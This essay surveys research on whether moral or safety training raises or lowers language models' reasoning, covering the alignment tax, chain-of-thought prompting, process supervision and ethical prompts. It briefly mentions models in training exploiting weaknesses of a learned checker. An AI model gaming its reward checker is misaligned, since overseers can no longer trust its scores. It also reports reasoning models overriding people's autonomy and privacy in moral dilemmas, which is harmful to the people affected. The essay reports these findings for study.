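# Do moral or safety constraints improve reasoning in language models?

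## The claim and what it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The companies that build these models train them to follow rules, such as refusing to help with weapons or telling the user the truth. Since at least 2021, researchers have measured how such rules affect a model's ability to solve problems in mathematics, science and programming. Some expect a loss and have found one, while others report gains. Some researchers and commentators say that making a model moral or safe also makes it reason better.

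A moral constraint is a rule or value about right and wrong that developers prompt or train a model to respect. A safety constraint is a rule against harmful output, which developers may or may not justify to the model in moral terms. For example, a model can learn to refuse questions about nerve agents without processing any text that explains why poisoning people is wrong. If it then does better or worse at algebra, the change may have had nothing to do with morality.

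### How developers make a model, and where a constraint can enter

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token, a word or part of a word, slightly better. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues used 400 billion tokens, more than half from filtered web pages and a tenth from Python code. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not dependably answer a question, because questions on web pages are often followed by more questions.

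That text already contains plenty of moral talk. Developers can add more, or a better kind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting synthetic data into the ordinary training mix and reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities". *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes intervening a little later, between pretraining and the steps that turn a base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers, and developers add a safety constraint by including refusals or careful replies among the examples. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or another model chooses (RLAIF), and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Here the safety constraint is one of the criteria for choosing. Raters may prefer the harmless answer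 to the harmful one, and in constitutional AI a model criticises, revises and ranks answers using a written list of principles.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The model learns to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps that precede its answer. Developers can reward safe behaviour in the same way. *SAVeR²* (2026) first fine-tunes a reasoning model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and applies several rewards that can be verified automatically.

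Developers can also put the constraint in the prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's question, without changing the model's parameters. Askell and colleagues did this with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

"Moral training" can mean a few thousand words of instructions or billions of tokens of text, and it can come before or after the model has learned to reason. There is no strong reason to expect all of these to have the same effect.

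### What reasoning benchmarks measure

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with checkable answers. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems. AIME uses problems from an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders, even with a search engine. The score is the share of correct answers, often averaged over several attempts.

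Tests such as AIME are appealing because they score only the final answer, so nobody has to judge the quality of the reasoning. This is also their main limitation. A correct answer can follow from a faulty chain of thought, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have solved the problem. These tests also don't measure most of what people call good judgement, such as noticing that a question rests on a false premise, weighing incomplete evidence, or deciding which of several problems deserves attention. Moral training that improved these skills but not mathematical ability would not raise a model's AIME score.

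Scores on small test sets are also noisy. If we treat the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond as a random sample, the score of a model with a true success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 198), so a reported gain of two points on one run may well be luck.

### The alignment tax

*Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, defines the tax as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with making sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. "Aligned" roughly means that the system acts on the intentions and values people want it to. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. Only the performance tax bears directly on reasoning,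 and papers on reasoning models often call it the safety tax.

In its simplest form, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses, the alignment tax is a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 problems before the training and 640 afterwards. The tax is 70 − 64 = 6 percentage points. If it solves 730 afterwards instead, the tax is 70 − 73 = −3 points, which is called a negative alignment tax.

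Some definitions of the safety tax do not allow for a gain. *SAVeR²* sets the tax at zero whenever the score holds steady or rises, so the figure cannot show an improvement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax to mean that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which rules out an improvement by definition.

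The choice of baseline matters even more. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures change from the pretrained model's score, whereas *SAVeR²* compares a finished reasoning model with the same model after safety training. A pretrained model may fail a test because it has never learned to answer in the expected form. Almost any later training will then seem to improve its reasoning, whatever the training's moral content.

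The remedy is a matched control, a comparison model trained in the same way on the same amount of similar data, with only the moral content replaced. If the model in the example rises from 700 to 730 correct answers and its control rises to 745, the tax is negative, but the moral content has lowered the score by 1.5 points relative to the control.

Leike preferred to measure the performance tax in computation. If an aligned model needs T% more computation per task to match its score before alignment, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike's essay gives a tax of 40%, but this seems to be a mistake. The other nine tenths of the tasks still need one answer each, so the total is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the original computation, a tax of 30%. This measure is useful to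 a company that has to pay for the computation, but the plain difference in scores is easier to interpret when the question is about reasoning.

### Four claims that people run together

At least four different statements go about under the heading "alignment helps capability":

1. Techniques that researchers invented for safety also improve reasoning.
2. Developers can train safety and reasoning together without loss.
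3. Moral content itself improves reasoning.
4. Better reasoning improves moral behaviour.

The title question is the third. Most of the evidence that people offer for it belongs to one of the others.

A technique developed for safety can also improve performance. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a safety method OpenAI proposed in 2018, in which AI systems debate each other so that a judge can tell which is right. The method also improved accuracy in classifying images. This is a real benefit of safety research, but recognising an image is not a moral task, and a researcher with no interest in safety could have thought of debate too.

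A more modest aim is to make a model safer without reducing its general ability, as *SAVeR²* sets out to do. Complete success would refute the view that a loss is inevitable, but it would not support the claim that morality improves reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, sensibly asks researchers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss. It also discusses the "shallow alignment hypothesis", according to which some forms of later training change a model's refusals more readily than its broader knowledge and reasoning. Studies have traced refusal to localised components in particular model families, but the survey warns that this does not show reasoning circuits to be unchanged everywhere. Where the hypothesis holds, it counts against large gains as much as large losses, because training that barely changes reasoning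 can neither improve nor damage it much.

The claim that better reasoning improves moral behaviour is the reverse of the claim that moral constraints improve reasoning, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that reasoning aimed specifically at safety made a model more robust against hostile prompts. It also tested two strong general reasoning models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which did well on reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on the safety tasks. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematics problems can weaken a model's safety. To isolate the effect of reasoning, it used a matched control set with the same inputs, in which the model only had to copy earlier text. Even if better reasoning did improve moral behaviour, that would not be evidence that moral behaviour improves reasoning.

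### Who holds what

The expectation of a tax is the older position. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, and their paper describes the tax as a general concern. But with the prompt of 14 conversations, only their smaller models wrote worse code, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters wrote noticeably better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size showed a small tax, though changes in formatting moved the scores by much more. Askell and colleagues discussed these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". The improvement in coding is limited evidence about morality, because the prompt contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request and instead showed an assistant being accurate and helpful,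 qualities that are also useful in programming.

Leike's essay also mentions cases in which alignment training raised scores on several benchmarks. He worried that customers who care about some ability would move to a less aligned competitor that has more of it, and he thought that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had already made the point that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. According to Leike, training the first version of InstructGPT lowered its scores on some tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the fine-tuning.

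There is also a theoretical argument for expecting constraints to make reasoning worse. A system that pursues one goal can do at least as well at that goal as a system that must also serve a second, because the second goal can only rule options out. This is mathematically correct for ideal optimisers, but a trained language model is far from the best possible reasoner. Extra training could make it better or worse, and we can't tell which from this argument.

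AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued for the opposite outcome in a LessWrong post on 18 September 2024. The forum's wiki gives "No Tax" as the best case, but AE Studio proposed a better one, in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. The company reasoned that competition is pushing developers towards ever more capable systems, so they will adopt a safety technique out of self-interest if it also raises ability. Its main example was RLHF, which makes models less toxic and which every leading laboratory uses, and it cited gains that Anthropic had reported in 2022. Its other examples were rewards for individual reasoning steps and, more speculatively, "prosocial" designs with something like empathy built in. In 2025 AE Studio followed up with a list of ten studies.

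The definition and the examples do not quite match. "More capable because aligned" is a claim about what a model is aligned to, while RLHF and step-by-step rewards are techniques that developers can use to train a model toward any goal. The prosocial designs come closest to the title question, but the post only expressed hope for them and reported no measurements.

AE Studio also observed that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model. One reader replied that usefulness and alignment measure much the same thing in that comparison. He suggested that with a real alignment tax, the base model would be hard to get useful work from but would show great competence given exactly the right prompt and some luck, while the tuned model would reliably produce novice code. Ruling that out requires knowing the best the base model can do, which ordinary use does not reveal.

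*Alignment is capability*, an essay of December 2025, claims in its title that the two are the same thing, which is a stronger thesis than AE Studio's claim that one influences the other. Whether it holds depends on how alignment is defined. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program. If alignment means doing what the user intends, and the user intends to win, then a program that wins more often is both more aligned and more capable. That definition makes the thesis close to a truism. The thesis becomes a substantive claim if alignment also includes refusing what the user intends, and moral and safety constraints have most of their effect in those cases.

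The political version of the tax concerns truth more than reasoning. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), states that ideological biases or social agendas built into AI models can distort the quality and accuracy of their output. One of its three examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it is still in force. In October 2026 the Defense Department issued contract language to implement it. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors will have 15 business days to answer a notice of an apparent violation.

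The examples in the order are anecdotes about pictures and one odd verbal answer. They show that a badly chosen rule can produce false output, which few people would dispute, but they do not measure reasoning. The order's remedy is for models to prize truth and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Developers have to train that norm into a model like any other, and honesty was one of the three aims Askell and colleagues set for their assistant. The order's objection is therefore to particular values, not to value training as such.

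### Two objections to the negative tax

The best criticism of AE Studio's post came from its first readers, one of whom asked which part of a technique improves a model's ability. An AI agent will probably plan better if its developers make it think through the consequences of each action before it acts. They can have it check whether the action will succeed and what it will cost, and they can add a check on whether the action is ethical. The added check takes a little more time, so the ethical part by itself carries a small positive tax, even though the benefit of thinking ahead far outweighs the time it takes. The reader applied the same test to RLHF. He expected that ability would improve, not suffer, if developers told the raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness.

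AE Studio conceded that it may be too simple to call a whole technique negative-tax when a small change to it could produce a badly behaved model. It then distinguished techniques that developers can use for either purpose from those that inherently serve both, and kept RLHF in the second group. The company thought it was a stretch to count refusals as lost ability, because RLHF changes far more about a model than its willingness to use rude words.

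That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Because RLHF affects a model so widely, it is hard to say which of the raters' preferences produced the gain. The reader had in effect described a control, a model trained on helpfulness alone, and the reply cited no result from one.

Another reader thought it far too hasty to treat a negative average "alignment tax" as good news about future safety. The term can mean the average amount by which alignment work makes AI less useful, or it can mean how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative system than the nearest dangerous one. The average can be negative while the gap in difficulty stays wide, because a technique that improves today's assistants may do little for the hard part of making a very powerful system safe, and may help the builders of dangerous systems just as much.

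AE Studio agreed that gains from alignment research do not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, and said it was not celebrating every such gain. It hoped for techniques that improve safety and ability inseparably, so that a developer who only wants the most capable system has to accept the safety too. This strategy is coherent, but it depends on the inseparability that the first objection had put in doubt. If developers can remove the ethical part and keep the gain, those who care only about capability will.

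## Step-by-step reasoning and checking without moral content

Some of the largest gains on reasoning benchmarks have come from techniques with no moral content. The simplest is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A moral instruction may also make a model write more steps, and the extra steps alone could raise its score.

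### One problem, answered with and without steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) illustrated the method with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a solved example about tennis balls. When the example gave only the final answer, the model also gave only a final answer, 27, which is wrong. When the example spelled out its arithmetic (5 balls plus 2 cans of 3 balls makes 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

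A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does very little computation when it answers immediately. Each token it writes also becomes part of the input for the next. In a word problem about apples, for example, once the model has written that 3 are left, it only has to add 6.

With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K and from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, an older set of multi-step arithmetic problems. On problems that need a single operation, it scored 94.1% either way. Small models tended to get worse because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. For example, a GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K.

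Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA 137B, another Google model, had reached the right answer on GSM8K. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two (the main text and the appendix give different counts). They warned that a correct answer is much weaker evidence of good reasoning when the model chooses between a few options, as it does on GPQA Diamond.

Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model's response back to it with a closing phrase to prompt the final answer. With "Let's think step by step" added, a version of GPT-3 solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems instead of 17.7%, and its score on GSM8K rose by about 30 points, to 40.7%.

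"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports how accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, changes with the phrase added to the prompt. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7%, "Let's think like a detective step by step" gave 70.3%, and "Let's think" gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as no phrase, and "It's a beautiful day" gave 13.1%. None of these phrases has any moral content, yet the best and worst scores are more than 65 points apart. Comparing a moral prompt with no prompt therefore can't show whether a difference comes from the moral content or from the invitation to think.

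Reasoning in steps did not help the model answer commonsense questions on two tests. On CommonsenseQA, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, it rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the gain came from the format of the answer. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would get right about half the time, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form. When Kojima and colleagues changed the closing phrase to a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them.

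### Where the gain lies

Writing out steps helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers containing 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers. Steps raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks together, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

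Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, gave the same result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. A set of moral questions within MMLU was one of the few apparent exceptions in the literature, but each of these questions asks for two verdicts at once, and Sprague and colleagues thought the steps helped the model combine them.

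One experiment tested why steps help. Models first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing. Most of the gain came from working through the plan, and little came from having one. In most cases, running the plan with a Python interpreter or a logic solver worked better still. This suggests that chain of thought is a rough substitute for such tools. A moral rule seems unlikely to produce the same benefit unless it also made the model work more carefully.

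The instruction also matters less now than in 2022. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that it modestly improved average performance in models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer. A newsletter, *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), puts the report's gains at 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and mentions a loss for another model.

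This is expected because a reasoning model writes out its steps whether or not the user asks. Worked examples can even do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when an example shares many words with the new question, a reasoning model often treats the two as the same problem and copies the example's steps, sometimes including the conclusion. The model's age therefore matters when interpreting a report that a moral prompt improved reasoning. A model from 2022 might have gained as much from "think step by step", but that explanation is much weaker for a current reasoning model.

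### What does the work

Wei and colleagues tested whether extra output helps regardless of what it contains. They prompted LaMDA 137B to write dots before its answer, one for each character of the equation that solves the problem. With the dots, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, against 6.5% with ordinary prompting and 14.3% with chain of thought. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. So the extra output has to contain reasoning and come before the answer. The comparison was slightly unfair to the dots, though, because an equation is much shorter than a full written solution.

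The steps in the examples may not have to be right. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples so that the reasoning made no sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. In the rewritten version, the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adding 35 gives 45, and subtracting an unexplained 6 gives 39.

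On 800 GSM8K problems, a version of GPT-3 scored 15.4% with no steps in the examples, 48.5% with valid steps and 39.5% with these invalid ones. According to the paper's abstract, invalid steps preserve over 80–90% of the performance, but that is a share of the whole score. On GSM8K, invalid steps produced about 73% of the gain that valid steps did ((39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4)). When the model got the right answer, its own steps were nearly always valid, so it had not imitated the faulty logic. Wang and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reason mainly in pretraining, and that the examples showed it what form its answer should take.

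Other changes lowered the score far more. Putting the parts of the example solutions in the wrong order reduced it to 23.1%. Replacing the solutions with steps unrelated to the question reduced it to 11.0%, which is worse than giving no steps. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's solutions from this condition and found that 15 went off topic.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Berkeley, examined the same question through training instead of prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 4,618 long solutions by a reasoning model, including its false starts, checks and changes of approach. They then damaged the solutions in various ways, trained a fresh copy of the model on each version, and averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

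| Training solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All thinking steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a long chain of thought is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The claim about structure is well supported. Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain, and the loss is clear on MATH-500, where the score fell from 89.2% to 81.8%, a difference of 37 problems. Imitating the style of a reasoning model wasn't enough. With two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used phrases like "wait" 45 times as often as before training,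 but its average score was only 53.5%.

The second half of that claim is too strong. Training on wrong answers kept about two thirds of the gain (6.4 of 9.6 points), and training on solutions with random digits throughout left the model nearly useless. The small differences near the top of the table are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but makes up a quarter of the average. The model trained on wrong answers solved three fewer of them than the model trained on correct solutions, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between their averages.

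If the organisation of a text matters so much, essays of moral deliberation might improve mathematical reasoning because they are long, orderly and full of second thoughts, and similar essays on choosing a bicycle would help just as much. Neither study tested this, since all the training solutions and worked examples concerned the kinds of problem on which the models were later scored. Wang and colleagues found that performance collapsed when the steps were irrelevant, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation. But anyone who trains a model on moral reasoning and sees its scores rise still has to rule it out, using a comparison text with the same length and structure as the moral one.

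### Rewarding each correct step

Prompts and examples only show a model how to lay out its reasoning. Process supervision gives it feedback on every step. Usually a second model, called the reward model, learns from labelled solutions to score new ones. Outcome supervision labels each solution only by whether it succeeds as a whole.

If a model solves the apple problem by writing 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 8, outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong. Process supervision marks the first step right and the second wrong, so the feedback identifies the mistake. If another solution reads 23 + 6 = 28 and then 28 − 20 = 9, the two errors cancel out, and outcome supervision rewards both because the final answer is correct.

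In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared feedback on each step with feedback on whole solutions in competition mathematics. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled each collection in three ways. In the first two, a large reward model replaced human judges and labelled either every step or the solution as a whole. In the third, the label depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Reward models trained on the step labels did significantly better with every amount of data. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels also did better than those trained on final-answer checks, which approve faulty solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

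Since only the kind of label differed, this is good evidence that feedback on steps helps. *TextualVerifier* (2025) cites a score of 78.2% for the method on MATH, the source of MATH-500, and calls this significantly better than outcome-only approaches. The reward model reached that score by choosing among many candidate solutions written by another model, so the score reflects skill in checking as well as solving.

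OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the result, called it "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". The company gave two reasons for treating step-by-step feedback as an alignment method. It directly rewards the model for following a process that people approve of, and it is more likely to produce reasoning that people can understand. Outcome supervision may reward a bad process if the result looks right.

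These are sensible reasons to want process supervision in a safe system. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reader objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and bore on safety only by analogy. Given the design, that seems right to me, because the labels constrained correctness. People approve of "3 + 6 = 9" because it is true, and a step that is correct in this sense could also be part of a plan for fraud. An experiment to measure how much a safety constraint reduces performance would need labels that mark some correct and useful steps as unacceptable.

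Later work relies less on human approval. Human labels for every step are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to avoid them. One of these, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This keeps the feedback on each step but removes the human judgement of the process, which was one of OpenAI's main reasons for calling the technique alignment.

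OpenAI also hoped that a negative tax would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, but they have done so only in part. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards outcomes, and that step-level reward models often give noisy scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes that such models typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a learned checker, whereas a program that compares final answers is harder to fool. The safer-looking method did not become standard despite a gain in one careful comparison, which counts against AE Studio's argument that competition will spread such techniques by itself.

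### AE Studio's ten examples

AE Studio made that argument to policymakers in its 2025 essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. The essay lists ten studies of techniques that are "often framed as" safety measures but also improve performance. The table below follows the essay's summaries.

| Technique | What it constrained or changed | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
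| Aligner | A small added model corrects answers towards preferred ones | Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty |
| Shepherd | A critic model finds errors and suggests fixes | Whether people and GPT-4 preferred its critiques |
| Verification-guided chain of thought | The model checks each of its own steps | Accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions |
| Multi-objective RLHF | Training towards several aims, including helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Success on those aims |
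| Model averaging after RLHF | Averages the parameters from before and after RLHF | Balance between alignment and retained abilities |
| RAG-Reward | Rewards preferred answers that draw on retrieved documents | Factual accuracy and invented claims |
| Critique fine-tuning | The model learns to criticise incorrect solutions | Mathematical reasoning |
| Step-KTO | Marks each step and the final answer correct or incorrect | Accuracy on hard mathematics benchmarks |
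| Feature-guided activation additions | Adjusts the model's internal activity to steer its output | Precision of control over behaviour |
| Evolving deeper thinking | The model generates, combines and refines candidate answers | Success on complex planning tasks |

Four of the ten report gains in mathematics, commonsense reasoning or planning: verification-guided chain of thought, critique fine-tuning, Step-KTO and evolving deeper thinking. In each, the model checks its work, learns from marked errors or searches for a better answer. Critique fine-tuning needed only about 50,000 examples and an hour of training to match models that had used far more data, but the critiques concerned mistakes in mathematics. AE Studio calls this training an "alignment-focused objective" and describes the search for better plans as "aligning the inference process itself". If "aligning" covers any technique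 that pushes a model towards a better answer, then alignment improves reasoning by definition.

Only two of the summaries, those of Aligner and multi-objective RLHF, include harmlessness as a training aim. AE Studio doesn't mention a reasoning benchmark for either. The summaries report that models became both more harmless and more helpful, but a more helpful answer need not contain better reasoning.

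Model averaging is useful, but it is an odd choice for the list because it is meant to reduce a loss of ability caused by RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the study behind it, looks for the best compromise between alignment and the abilities that RLHF erodes. AE Studio promises "minimal loss of pre-trained knowledge" in its summary.

AE Studio claims only that the evidence undermines the blanket assumption that safety always reduces capability, not that every alignment technique has a negative tax. There is a reasonable case for this, because a critic that finds errors in a proof might later help people find dangerous steps in an agent's plan, and research on such critics would then serve both purposes. This is the first of the four claims, that techniques from safety research can also improve reasoning, and process supervision is its best example. The second claim, that developers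 can train safety and reasoning together without loss, would need results on both from the same model, which AE Studio's summaries don't include. None of this work supports the third claim, that moral content itself improves reasoning, because none of the reasoning gains came from an experiment that added or removed moral content.

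## Moral instructions in the prompt

Researchers can easily test the effect of a moral instruction without changing the model. They ask the same question twice, once with an ethical instruction and once with a neutral one, and compare the answers. They have mostly done this with moral questions. Tests on problems unrelated to ethics are much rarer, although they are more relevant to whether moral or safety constraints improve reasoning.

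### Ethical and neutral prompts on moral questions

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 open models, with up to 123 billion parameters, on four collections of moral questions. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Questions in one collection, Value Kaleidoscope, ask whether a given value supports or opposes a given action. For example, one asks whether the right to work supports or opposes rejecting a job offer at the last minute, and the expected answer is "supports".

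All 12 models answered under four different prompts. The plainest asked only for the answer. A neutral reasoning prompt asked the model to explain its thinking before it answered. The ethical prompt told the model to play a person in the situation who believes in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and achievement. It then told the model to reconsider its answer using care ethics, which emphasises empathy and responsibility within relationships. The last prompt, which contained no ethical theory, asked for "first-principles reasoning", in which the model breaks the situation down into fundamental truths, works out how they bear on the value in question and draws a logical conclusion.

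Chakraborty and colleagues compared the prompts using a regression that allowed for differences between models and datasets. Neutral reasoning scored 3.6 percentage points higher than the answer-only prompt, the ethical prompt 3.7 points higher and first-principles reasoning 7.3 points higher. Asking for ethical reasoning therefore helped by only 0.1 points more than asking for neutral reasoning.

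The next table averages the paper's accuracy figures over the 12 models, in per cent.

| Dataset | Answer only | Neutral reasoning | Schwartz's values and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

The ethical prompt did slightly better than the neutral one on three datasets but worse on ETHICS, where the neutral prompt did better with 8 of the 12 models. Across all 48 model-dataset pairs, the ethical prompt did better in 29, worse in 18 and the same in one. It may have done worse on ETHICS partly because it was a poor match for the dataset. The experiment used the portion of ETHICS that deals with duties and rules, while care ethics puts relationships first.

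The neutral prompt is nearly a matched control, but the ethical prompt is longer and also makes the model analyse the situation twice and check whether its answer still stands. Chakraborty and colleagues had also picked the ethical prompt as the best of 32 combinations of a value system and an ethical theory, using two of the models and the same four datasets. Both facts should have favoured the ethical prompt, which makes its lead of 0.1 points even less impressive. The choice of value system and theory didn't matter much either, since the 32 combinations averaged between 59.1% and 62.7%.

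The job-offer question suggests why first-principles reasoning did better. Under the neutral prompt, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered "oppose" on the grounds that a late rejection breaks an implied contract with the employer. That is a sensible point about job offers, but the question was about the right to work. Under the first-principles prompt, its answer was "support", because this right concerns the freedom to choose one's employment and has nothing to do with timing. The prompt kept the model to the question, which would be just as useful in a problem with no moral content.

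However, the version of this prompt in the paper's appendix has a slot for the correct answer, although the paper states elsewhere that the models had to work out the answer themselves. The slot is probably a misprint, because models that were given the answers would be unlikely to score only 54% to 79%. Still, the 7.3-point gain is less reliable than the comparison between the neutral and ethical prompts, whose printed versions have no such slot.

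Higher accuracy here means closer agreement with particular judgements. GPT-4 wrote the labels for Value Kaleidoscope, and people then validated them. UniMoral supplies a self-description of the annotator who judged the dilemma, such as someone who calls themselves a people pleaser. A model could get better at predicting these judgements without becoming any wiser about ethics. The paper concludes that explicit moral structure consistently improves accuracy. That is a fair conclusion when the comparison is with a model that answers without reasoning, but the advantage over neutral reasoning is neither consistent nor large.

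Longer moral instructions can also improve one part of an answer without changing the rest. *MedConstBench* (2026) put four constitutions, or written sets of principles, in the prompts of ten models. It scored their answers to medical ethics questions on four standard principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm, and justice. Beneficence was already near its maximum and barely changed. Autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most, and no constitution improved all four principles at once. Moral instructions evidently change how much weight a model gives to particular values.

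### When reasoning changes moral answers

In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, reasoning brought moral answers closer to the expected ones, but other studies have found that it can make them worse or simply different. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022), which appeared in the same year as the prompt "Let's think step by step", examined bias and toxicity in step-by-step answers and advised against assuming that such prompting is harmless. It studied models of that time, which had not been trained to produce long chains of thought.

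A more recent paper from the NeurIPS conference, *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, compared fast, intuitive answers with reasoned ones on taboos, conflicts between principles for AI, and trolley problems, in which someone has to choose who will die in an unavoidable accident. Models that answered without reasoning agreed more closely with human intuitions. Those that reasoned tended to decide by consequences or rules, and they sometimes overrode autonomy and privacy.

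The paper describes this change as a shift away from human values. The change makes the answers worse only if the intuitions were right. People may also give up their first reaction when they think about a dilemma for longer.

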